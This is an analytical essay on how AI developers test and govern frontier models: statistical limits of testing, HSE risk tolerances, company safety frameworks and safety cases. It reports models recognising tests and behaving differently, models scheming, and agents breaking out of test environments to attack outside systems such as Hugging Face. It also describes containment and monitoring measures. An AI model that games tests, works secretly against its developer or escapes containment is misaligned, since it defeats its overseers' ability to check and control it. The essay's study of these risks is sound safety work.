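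Finally, a language model, unlike a flight computer, can sometimes recognise that it is being tested, for instance because the situation is artificial or resembles published tests. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test may pass 10,000 tests and still misbehave in ordinary use. More tests of the same kind would not help, but more realistic ones might. OpenAI tries to make tests more realistic by replaying records of past programming sessions. Developers still can't be sure that a model hasn't recognised a test, so they can't say how well a good result predicts its behaviour in ordinary use.

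Kroll and colleagues would object to treating AI as a special case. They write that AI systems are "not so novel nor resistant to assessment", and that people can study them with methods developed for other hazardous systems. They treat a model's benchmark score as a fact about one component. Accidents can happen even when every component works as intended, so a perfect score would not make a hospital's or a bank's system safe. This is sound advice for a hospital, which knows its own staff, patients and procedures, but it is less helpful to the developer of a general chatbot, who would have to analyse the setting in which each customer uses it.

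### Humanity's First Exam

A language model can also give different answers to the same question, because its choice of words is normally partly random. Most benchmarks report the share of questions a model answers correctly on one attempt, or whether it succeeds at least once in several. In *Humanity's First Exam*, published on 24 November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google measured how often models answer a question correctly on every attempt.

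The exam has 544 questions in groups of four closely related ones, all meant to be easy for people. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign. Of the 18 models tested, the five best answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. In every group, these five found a right answer at least once. But when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a group, their average fell to 86%. The best scored 92%, and the weakest of the 18 models did far worse.

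The leading models had the necessary ability but did not always use it. Of all wrong answers, 73% involved misreading a picture. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these errors than with questions about text and symbols.

These figures do not measure an everyday failure rate, and they probably make the models look worse than a random sample of easy questions would. Each group grew out of a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, and the researchers also chose questions for which a failure would look absurd. Still, a sample of this size could not establish high reliability. If a model answered 544 independent questions perfectly, the rule of three would still allow a failure rate of about one in 180 on similar questions.

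Developers need different measures for what a model can do and for how reliably it refuses. If a model can help make a biological weapon even once in many attempts, that is enough to worry about. But one refusal is no reassurance, because the user can ask again. If a model refuses a dangerous request 97% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who asks 20 times has a 46% chance of getting an answer, a risk that is easy to miss when looking only at the average refusal rate. Companies can make this harder by watching for repeated attempts.

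### Learning from real use

AI developers reply that real use provides evidence that no laboratory can. They can release a model first to their own staff, then to selected customers and finally to everybody, and stop if something goes wrong. In purely statistical terms, this is a strong argument. If the hypothetical chatbot service first sent 1% of its billion daily requests to a new model, it would have 10 million trials in one day. A day without failures would put the upper limit after full release at 300 failures a day, compared with 300,000 after the laboratory test. Similarly, a fault that occurs once in 5,000 years on one computer will occur about once a day among two million computers.

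The programmer Derek Jones made a similar point about cars in an exchange with Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Jones called the estimate that 8.8 billion miles of test driving would take 400 years "just silly", because it assumed only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether anyone could show that the cars were safe before large numbers of them were allowed on the roads. Crash records from a large fleet come too late for that, because the public has already taken the risk. Strigini compared this with airliners. Most types have turned out to be very safe, but a regulator has to judge in advance whether a new type will be one of the few that kill many passengers before engineers correct the design.

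How well staged release works therefore depends on the type of failure. It works when a chatbot gives broken code, misunderstands a common dialect or refuses harmless questions, because these failures are frequent, users notice and complain, and the company can correct them before they do much damage. AI developers probably learn from these failures faster than any aircraft maker could. Staged release also works for some serious faults if there is a warning first, such as a model trying to get round a minor restriction during internal use.

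Staged release works less well when nobody notices the failure. A user who receives a plausible but false medical answer may never find out, and the company will count the conversation as a success. Early users may also differ from later ones. Two months of use by selected companies reveals little about how a model responds to teenagers in distress or to criminals, who may appear only when the public gets access. A company can partly compensate by checking a random sample of conversations itself, but someone must still be chosen to judge the answers.

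Evidence of a failure comes too late if the failure does great and permanent harm the first time it happens. If a model helps somebody release a dangerous virus, the developer will learn that its safeguards were inadequate but can't undo the damage. The same is true if a model copies itself out of the developer's control.

A clean record before such an event is also weak evidence of safety. Suppose a new model has been in use for ten weeks without a catastrophe, which is about the time between versions of Claude Mythos in 2026. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who knew nothing else would give it only a 16% chance of getting through another year without one. Most people would rightly be more optimistic, but because of what they already believed, since the ten weeks add very little evidence. How far even this record applies to the next version depends on how similar the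 two versions are.

In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that some systems might reasonably start with less strict requirements while experience builds up. But they wanted regulators to call this a decision about acceptable risk and not pretend that the technical evidence supported it. Strigini later noted that rapid adoption of driverless cars might make roads safer sooner, but would shift risk from future road users to present ones. With AI, the people who bear the early risk may not be users at all. The victim of a cyberattack, for example, has no say in when a company releases the model used in it.

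## How much risk is acceptable, and who decides

A regulator that permits a dangerous technology accepts that the technology may kill some people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, publishes how much of this risk it will tolerate. It first developed its approach for nuclear power stations. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the approach to all industries in 2001, after a consultation that drew more than 150 responses.

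### Limits for one person and for a crowd

HSE's upper limit on the risk of death is 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public and 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker. The public limit is lower because HSE is stricter about risks people have not chosen to take. Below 1 in a million a year, it considers a risk broadly acceptable and usually asks for no further safety measures.

Many industrial risks lie between these limits. According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with large stocks of dangerous chemicals, such risks are tolerable only if they are "as low as reasonably practicable". The limits are guidelines, but operators have a legal duty to reduce risk. Since a 1949 court case about a death in a mine, they have been able to refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly out of proportion to its benefit.

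Suppose a £50,000 barrier would cut the yearly risk of death for each of 100 neighbours by 1 in 100,000 and would last 40 years. It would save 0.04 lives on average. HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million in 2001, so the benefit is worth about £40,000. The barrier costs more than that, but not grossly more, so the operator has to build it.

A limit on each person's risk does not account for how many people could die together. A plant with ten neighbours and a plant with 10,000 could both meet it, though an explosion at the second would be a national disaster. HSE therefore added that the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people at a single site should be no more than 1 in 5,000 a year. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* explains that society may want extra control over major disasters and over threats that people don't understand. The limits also vary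 by industry, since people accept some hazards more readily than others, as HSE noted in its guidance on nuclear power.

### A limit for a catastrophe that affects everyone

HSE did not write these rules for threats to all of humanity, but a short calculation shows what they would imply. Let p be the yearly chance of a catastrophe and f the share of people it would kill. Each person's yearly risk of dying in it is p × f, so the limit for the public requires

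p × f ≤ 1/10,000

The yearly chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone must stay below 1 in 10,000, or about 1% in a century. If five companies could each cause it, each could have a fifth of the total risk, or 1 in 50,000 a year. With 8.2 billion people alive, a risk at the limit still means 820,000 deaths a year on average.

The formula is even more permissive about smaller catastrophes. It would allow one that killed a tenth of humanity to happen once in 1,000 years. The rule for large accidents is much stricter. Fifty deaths once in 5,000 years is an average of 0.01 deaths a year, and to keep to that average, an event that killed 8.2 billion people could have a yearly chance of only about 1 in 820 billion. Nobody could demonstrate that a risk was that low. But the choice between the two rules changes the limit by a factor of 82 million, so it is a moral and political decision that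 engineers cannot make alone.

### What AI companies use instead

AI developers rarely state what probability of harm they would tolerate. Instead, they use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a safety framework requires stronger safeguards. For a model to cause a disaster, it must be capable of it, somebody must try (or the model must act on its own), the safeguards must fail and the attack must succeed. A capability threshold covers only the first condition. Developers prefer these thresholds because they can test what a model can do but can only guess how many people will try to misuse it.

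OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives someone with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development too. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI gives no figure for what is sufficient. It tracks a danger only if it can measure the relevant ability, so a serious danger that is hard to test for may get less attention.

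Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns models in a position to sabotage important work, and one concerns automated research. For each, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic states that it can't commit to following them alone. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace.

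Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports that must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the decision. If their case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and a separate trust that helps govern the company must also approve it.

Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in September 2025, also relies on what a model can do. It defines "critical capability levels" for misuse, automated AI research and models that might undermine human control, and uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one. The company reviews the case for safety before releasing a model that has reached a critical level. It recommends some safeguards for the whole industry, because they would do society little good if only one developer adopted them.

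All three companies therefore take competitors into account. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew criticism.

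Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over everyone else, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, which Anthropic must then match. Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless competitor, which is probably the situation people worry about most. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

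### Astra

OpenAI's 2025 framework required the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the framework left those safeguards to be defined later. Defining them became urgent on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Eleven days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs.

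OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and held back certain larger runs for longer. It restarted a large run on 28 August and rated Astra Critical on 1 September. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, and announced the release in its *Safety overview* (2026).

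OpenAI's case for release relied on several layers of protection. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to talk it past its restrictions on cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Sol tried to do so in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. Filters and monitoring were meant to catch what Astra did not refuse, and at first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that OpenAI expected these checks to interrupt some legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

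This is good evidence that Astra behaved better than its predecessor. It doesn't show how likely a severe attack was after release, and OpenAI did not publish what likelihood it would have considered too high. The company had to decide what a Critical model needed while one was waiting for release, and then judge whether it had done enough.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic would meet its threshold for automated research if progress doubled, or if its models became able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a normal year, so their combined effect grows ninefold. Progress would double if the combined effect grew 81-fold in one year, which would normally take two. In July 2026 the company clarified that the threshold would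 not be met if AI merely made up for a slowdown from other causes.

The evidence has been hard to judge. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. A survey of how people used the models provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

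Anthropic's announcement on 10 November that it had met the threshold relied partly on forecasts. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not think this model met the threshold. Both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction. Anthropic had also admitted to investors that it had in the past recognised a significant acceleration only after it happened, which is a good reason to let forecasts count. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and the filing did not specify which models Anthropic had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

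Anthropic does not have to stop if a model meets the threshold. The company plans to record all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research and closer checks of how its models behave. If a model crosses the threshold and the public version of its risk report omits important information, an outside reviewer must examine the report. When Zinner wrote, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications".

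OpenAI might not treat the same acceleration as critical. Its Critical threshold for self-improvement is a model that outperforms human research scientists, or progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months. The two companies measure from different starting points, but a developer whose progress had just doubled could have crossed Anthropic's threshold while remaining well below OpenAI's.

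### What company leaders expect

Some AI leaders have estimated the danger themselves. In a 2023 interview, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent. Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but gave no number.

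Amodei's figure is a personal judgement, not a calculation, and other experts give much higher or lower ones. He did not limit it to catastrophes that kill everyone. It also isn't a yearly rate, so it isn't directly comparable with HSE's yearly limits. Still, if he meant a catastrophe that would kill everyone, even a 10% chance would meet HSE's limit for the public only if it were spread over more than a thousand years.

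In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei worried in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might take over the internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, which is within OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but he did not give a probability.

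Critics find it hard to understand how people who hold such views can continue their work. *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It, compares Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 percent with NASA's requirement that a crewed launch have at most a 1 in 270 chance of killing its volunteer crew. It also recounts that Arthur Compton, a physicist in the American atomic bomb project, decided to leave if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above 3 in a million. The essay calls Amodei's estimate far too optimistic.

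### Benefits and competitors

If a technology would save lives, delaying it also leads to deaths. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Even the critics accept the general principle that caution can lead to deaths. In a footnote, *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that looser aviation rules might save lives overall, because fewer people would drive if flights were cheaper.

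Suppose advanced AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year, so that a year's delay would mean 10 million more deaths. A catastrophe that killed everyone would cause 8.2 billion deaths, 820 times as many. Counting only people alive today, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of such a catastrophe by more than about 0.12 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.88%. A person with a fatal illness might reasonably weigh this differently. But for anyone who thinks the risk is anywhere near Amodei's figure, the main question is whether an extra year would make AI even slightly safer.

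Amodei has changed his view on pausing AI development. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He now considers current models very informative, and believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

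He still worries that holding back could leave AI in the hands of authoritarian governments. Competition among American companies matters too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. OpenAI makes a similar argument about competitors. In late 2026, it proposed shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show adequate safeguards before continuing. The proposal left the exact threshold open (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026).

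The argument about competitors is partly right, since one company's restraint achieves little if another releases an equally dangerous model the next month. But every company can make this argument, including the one that others cite as their reason to continue. The operator of a chemical plant can't defend a dangerous design by saying that a competitor would build a worse one, because Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) holds both to the same standard. This is a strong reason for a public authority to set the limit on risk, although a national regulator can't bind companies abroad.

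Public rules would also partly answer the objection that many people exposed to the risk never agreed to it. Amodei himself writes that society must have a say in how the technology is used. The executives and boards who now decide on a release also have a commercial interest in it.

### Would a numerical limit help?

Some researchers want developers to state how much risk is too much. In 2024 Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung suggested, for example, a limit on how far a model may raise the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. They considered such risk limits more principled than capability thresholds but harder to check, so they advised companies to use the limits to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on those thresholds. They thought regulators ultimately have the most legitimate claim to set the risk limits. The physicist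 Max Tegmark has urged AI companies to follow Compton's example and calculate the chance of losing control of a highly advanced system before they build it.

The main doubt is whether anyone can calculate the risk. Nuclear engineers can start from the failure records of pumps and valves, but there are no records of AI catastrophes. Suppose an analyst multiplies four probabilities, one for each step on the way to a disaster, and gets 1 in 100,000 a year. If each of the four could be too high or too low by a factor of three, the true figure could be from about 1 in 1,200 to 1 in 8 million. By HSE's standards the risk could be unacceptable, tolerable or negligible, and a company that wanted to release its model could choose assumptions that gave a low figure. Established industries have trouble with such figures too. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by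 the safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, criticises how engineers use them.

A rough estimate can be enough when it is far from the limit. A chemical plant with a 10% chance of catastrophe would not get permission to open, even if the true figure were 5%. Near the limit, however, a rough estimate would seem more precise than it is.

HSE applies the same three categories to risks that nobody can quantify, and the duty to do whatever is reasonably practicable still applies. Under such a duty, OpenAI would have had to list the further safeguards it considered for Astra, such as another month of restricted access, and show that the cost of each was grossly out of proportion to the danger. The company was already spending heavily on monitoring, but no regulator could require it to explain why it did not do more.

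## Safety cases: a method borrowed from engineering and disputed in AI

The operator of a British oil platform has to give a regulator a safety case, a document that argues, with evidence, that the platform is acceptably safe. AI safety researchers began to adapt safety cases to AI in 2024, and OpenAI has since proposed rules for its own training runs that it hopes to develop into full safety cases. Some safety engineers complain that AI researchers use the name but leave out most of the method. Other critics doubt that the method can work for advanced AI at all.

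### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case always concerns a particular use in a particular environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes the definition from Britain's Ministry of Defence, which calls for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe under those conditions. Evidence that a pump is safe in fresh water therefore doesn't show that it is safe at sea.

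Many safety cases consist of claims, arguments and evidence. Lee and colleagues explain that a claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the model cannot carry out this attack". Evidence, such as test results, establishes facts, and the argument is the reasoning that links those facts to the claim. The argument is the easiest part to leave out because the link often seems obvious. Somebody who concludes that a model can't hack because it failed 50 hacking tests has assumed that the tests resemble real attacks, that the testers tried hard enough and that the model did not fail on purpose. Writing these assumptions down lets other people challenge them.

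*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, applies this structure to a model claimed to lack dangerous cyber abilities. The work came from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the British government's AI Safety Institute (AISI), since renamed the AI Security Institute. A developer using the template begins with risk models, which describe how someone could use the AI model to cause harm. The developer then chooses proxy tasks, or tests that stand in for the harmful acts, decides how to run them and connects the results to the main claim.

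A small safety case for a hypothetical model could start from the claim that releasing it to the public would not create an unacceptable risk of serious cyberattacks. The developer would then argue that the model could raise this risk only by helping beginners or by making experts more effective, so ruling out both is enough.

| | Beginners | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model can't guide a beginner through an attack on a company network | The model doesn't make experts much better at finding unknown security flaws |
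| Argument | The test network is easier to attack than a real one, so anyone who fails there would also fail in reality | Finding flaws in the test programs takes the same skills as finding them in widely used software |
| Evidence | None of 60 beginners completed the attack in a week with the model's help | Experts with the model found no more flaws than experts without it |

A reviewer can now look for weak points. By the rule of three, a trial with 60 beginners can't exclude a success rate of 5%, which would be alarming if thousands of people tried. The opening argument also leaves out the possibility that the model might attack a system nobody told it to attack, as an unreleased OpenAI model did in July 2026. This omission would be much harder to spot in a long report that only listed test results.

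The whole case is also weaker than its parts, because it depends on the opening argument, the two arguments in the table and the two pieces of evidence all being sound. If a reviewer is 90% sure of each of these five parts and the doubts are unrelated, the chance that all five are sound is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Depending on how the doubts are connected, it could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. With unrelated doubts, the reviewer would need to be about 99.8% sure of each part to be 99% sure of the whole case.

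Engineers often draw safety cases as diagrams, which make unsupported claims easy to see. Even specialists sometimes skip a step in the reasoning. Feakins and colleagues point out that the cyber template cites evidence for the claim that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but gives no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

### Piper Alpha and Nimrod

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. They suited goal-setting regulation, which leaves the choice of methods to the operator.

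The offshore oil industry also adopted safety cases, after explosions and fire destroyed the North Sea platform Piper Alpha on 6 July 1988 and killed 167 people. Workers had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance, and the night shift started the pump without knowing this. Even with a more detailed rule about pumps, the night shift would not have known that the valve was missing. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that operators submit safety cases to the regulator, and regulations made this compulsory in 1992. Operators then had to work out how a major accident could happen on their own platform, including through poor communication between shifts, and show how they would prevent it.

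But a safety case can fail. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that it had become a paperwork exercise. The people who prepared it assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because the type had been flying for more than 30 years, and they left unresolved about 40% of the hazards they had listed. Haddon-Cave found that a careful safety case would have identified the danger of fire and prevented the loss.

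Safety engineers call it "paper safety" when a safety case merely confirms what everyone already believes. The Nimrod team had a better excuse for this than any AI developer has, because the aircraft had been flying for three decades, which is far more experience than anyone has with a new model.

### From oil platforms to AI models

*Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, borrowed the method from six British industries and applied it to catastrophic risks from AI, meaning harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The paper described four ways to argue that a model is safe. A developer can argue that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls around the model would stop it, or that it would behave well even without them. For far more powerful systems, a developer might rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have proved trustworthy.

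Inability is the simplest of these arguments because it requires no assumptions about how the model would behave, but it stops working as models improve. Once OpenAI had rated Astra Critical, it could no longer argue that the model lacked dangerous cyber abilities, so it relied on layers of protection. A safety case for such a model needs evidence that each layer works and that one attack can't get through all of them. Such evidence is much harder to provide than evidence that a model fails a test.

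*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Buhl, Sett and colleagues, recommended that governments encourage companies to write and share safety cases, support outside reviewers and consider using safety cases to check compliance with future laws. AISI made safety cases a research programme that year, and its researchers later helped write sketches of other arguments, including one based on controls. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have referred to this research in their safety frameworks.

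Anthropic also wrote what its researcher Sam Bowman calls the first misalignment safety case, about the danger that a model might act against its developer's intentions. In a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman said that outside reviewers checked the facts and disagreed with some details but agreed that the risk was very low. Anthropic had planned to rely on an idea from its earlier writing, but Bowman no longer considered it very workable. The company then promised similar reports for all future models that advance the frontier. Reviewers may find it harder to agree in future, because the methods that show a weaker model to be safe may not work for a stronger one.

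### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI published its safety guidelines for reinforcement learning on 28 September 2026, after incidents in which its models had reached outside systems. Before a training run starts or continues, the team responsible must explain in writing why it considers the run safe. This document covers training, containment and monitoring, according to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*.

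For training, people and automated tools check the data, and AI agents look for exercises that a model could score highly on without doing the task properly. The team also tracks whether the model recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour. For containment, OpenAI has to secure the model's isolated environment and the computers that host it, and keep testers searching for gaps. It also keeps tamper-proof records of what its AI agents do. The monitoring system should catch nearly all misbehaviour of known types.

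Somebody from another team then writes a dissent report, after looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk independently. The training team has to reply. The documents go to a group of senior leaders that includes the head of safety, the chief scientist and a head or vice-president of research, and any one of them can stop the run.

Individual vetoes make it easier to stop a dangerous run. Suppose each of three reviewers has an even chance of noticing a fatal flaw, independently of the others. If one objection is enough, the group stops the run 87.5% of the time. If a majority has to object, the group stops it half the time. The advantage shrinks if the reviewers share blind spots, which these reviewers may, since they all read the same documents and work for the same company.

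Once training is under way, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert by its deadline. This is a good rule because it stops training when everyone is asleep or too busy to respond. However, it would probably not have helped on 20 September, when staff responded to the alert quickly but took two and a half hours to stop the job. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes a stricter, earlier OpenAI rule that required staff to halt a process unless they could confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If staff had applied that rule to this alert, the job would have ended about two hours sooner.

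Under the guidelines, if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI has to start a procedure to pause every affected run. A senior leader is personally responsible for each run's safety case and for the response to incidents, and this counts in performance reviews. The company's internal oversight bodies can read the documents, and auditors should get enough access to check them. After a serious incident, OpenAI has to investigate the cause, inform anyone affected outside the company as soon as possible, and publish its findings when the investigation ends.

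OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It says AI safety cases can't yet match those of older industries because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. When OpenAI published the guidelines, it was still putting them into practice internally and expected to revise them within weeks.

A dissent report is useful only if its writer feels free to criticise senior colleagues. That autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety case programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

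### Shaping a design or defending a release

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think that AI researchers have borrowed the wrong part of the method. Developers typically begin an AI safety case after the model exists, and argue that it is safe to release because testers found nothing seriously wrong. An aircraft, they write, is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights are only one part of the evidence.

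They would start the safety case before training. A developer might remove texts about biological weapons from the training data, or reject a new design that would make the model's reasoning harder to read. In their example, the developer can't remove every dangerous text from such a huge collection, so it trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Because that training is imperfect, the developer also has the model reason about safety rules before it answers. Some risk will remain, and a named person then has to accept it or pay for more safeguards. The developer records each decision as it is made, so a reviewer can later see which alternatives were considered.

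They also oppose separate safety cases for different stages, such as pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. They think a company's organisation and culture matter more as a model becomes more capable and harder to understand, and disagree with some AISI research that suggests these matter mainly for less capable systems.

Most of this criticism concerns how developers use safety cases, which they could change. The method doesn't require developers to wait until a model is finished, and Clymer and colleagues already noted that their framework could be adapted to decisions about training. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this by covering training data and the scoring of tasks. But the guidelines apply to reinforcement learning, so a team might not write its first safety case until after others had chosen the pretraining data and the model's basic design.

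Starting safety cases earlier would not give AI developers the kind of evidence aircraft designers have. An engineer who adds a second hydraulic system can predict what will happen when the first one fails, but a developer who removes texts about viruses from the training data has to train the model and test it to find out what it learned. Feakins and colleagues cite research in which OpenAI and Apollo Research reduced scheming (secretly working against the developer's wishes) from over 10% to under 1%. The researchers had a good reason for choosing their training method, but they could only learn how well it worked from tests, which a model may recognise. Records of design decisions would therefore improve AI safety cases, but the cases would still depend on testing.

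### Arguing for safety or reporting risk

Ryan Greenblatt objects in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025) that people who must argue that a model is safe will look for reasons to believe it. He expects this bias to be worse at AI companies, which would probably release the model even if nobody could write a good safety case. He prefers risk reports, which collect the best evidence on both sides. Such a report would cover incidents, broken commitments, employees' views of the danger, and any risks the company can't rule out. Outsiders without financial ties to the company would review it and comment on whatever the company removed before publication.

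The Nimrod safety case is good evidence for his concern, since its writers assumed the aircraft was safe and then produced a document concluding that it was. Haddon-Cave came to a similar conclusion and wanted to replace safety cases with "risk cases". Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected this idea. They agree with Greenblatt that developers should collect evidence of risk, but think a proper safety case already requires this.

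A new name may also change little. One reader replied to Greenblatt that people reluctant to write about extreme dangers in a safety case would be just as reluctant to do so in a risk report. Anthropic's experience gives this some support. The company already publishes risk reports, and METR, which could examine more than the public could, found weaknesses in those from February and August 2026. Biased judgement is therefore a problem of execution, and giving outsiders access probably does more to correct it than changing the format.

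The two formats differ when evidence is scarce. In a safety case, the developer has to show that the model is safe, so missing evidence counts against going ahead. Readers may take a risk report that finds no convincing evidence of danger as permission to continue. This matters because the companies control much of the evidence and can choose not to look for more. Greenblatt accepts that the burden of proof should rest on developers, but he expects them to respond with bad safety cases, and he doubts that a bad safety case would be shocking enough to make anyone stop them. He would let developers include a safety case in the risk report, where reviewers could criticise it. That seems a sensible compromise, provided somebody has the power to act on the criticism.

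He was also open to delaying the full version of his proposal until AI was speeding up progress in training methods by a factor of about 1.5. If METR's estimates for Anthropic are right, the company had probably passed that point by autumn 2026.

### Where the system ends

Austin Long, a doctoral student among the safety engineers at York, questions the method itself in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026). Long explains that an engineer first has to draw a boundary between the system, usually the parts the designer controls, and its environment, which is everything else. If the boundary is too narrow, the designer overlooks risks they are responsible for, and if it is too wide, they have to answer for things they can't control.

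The engineer then describes the system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it will work. A safety case covers only these conditions, and usually only intended use, not deliberate attacks. Long argues that anyone who tries to apply these steps to highly capable AI soon runs into unsolved scientific questions in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what an agent is and how it relates to the world around it.

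The boundary around an AI agent is hard to define. It could include only the trained network, or also the programs the agent can use, the accounts it can open and the copies of itself it can start. A pump stays inside the boundary its designers drew, but the model that broke into Hugging Face had left the test environment that was supposed to contain it. The intended conditions are just as hard to describe for a general chatbot, which has to handle almost any request. A safety case also has to cover attacks, because people constantly try to get past a chatbot's safeguards.

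A developer can avoid much of this by making a narrower claim. If a model only sorts letters in one hospital and can't send anything out, its boundary is clear and the hospital can describe its surroundings. OpenAI's training runs are also a better subject for a safety case than a public release, because the company decides what the model can reach. But the company has to show that a very capable model can't find a way out, which is partly a computer security problem. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields and that engineers have had trouble combining them in practice. So developers can't use the method unchanged for a model that can act against its own containment.

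Lee and colleagues propose keeping a safety case up to date by connecting its claims to live measurements, with one body checking each version and another storing it. This would help when a supplier changes a model or people start to use it differently, as long as somebody measures the change, but it would not help much with an ability that nobody thought to test for.

### A safety case as a condition for going ahead

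The dispute becomes more serious when a safety case decides whether a company may continue development. Under one popular proposal, a company would have to convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control before deploying it. If it could not, it would have to stop development until it had dealt with the auditors' concerns. Westover (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, argues against relying on this approach in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*.

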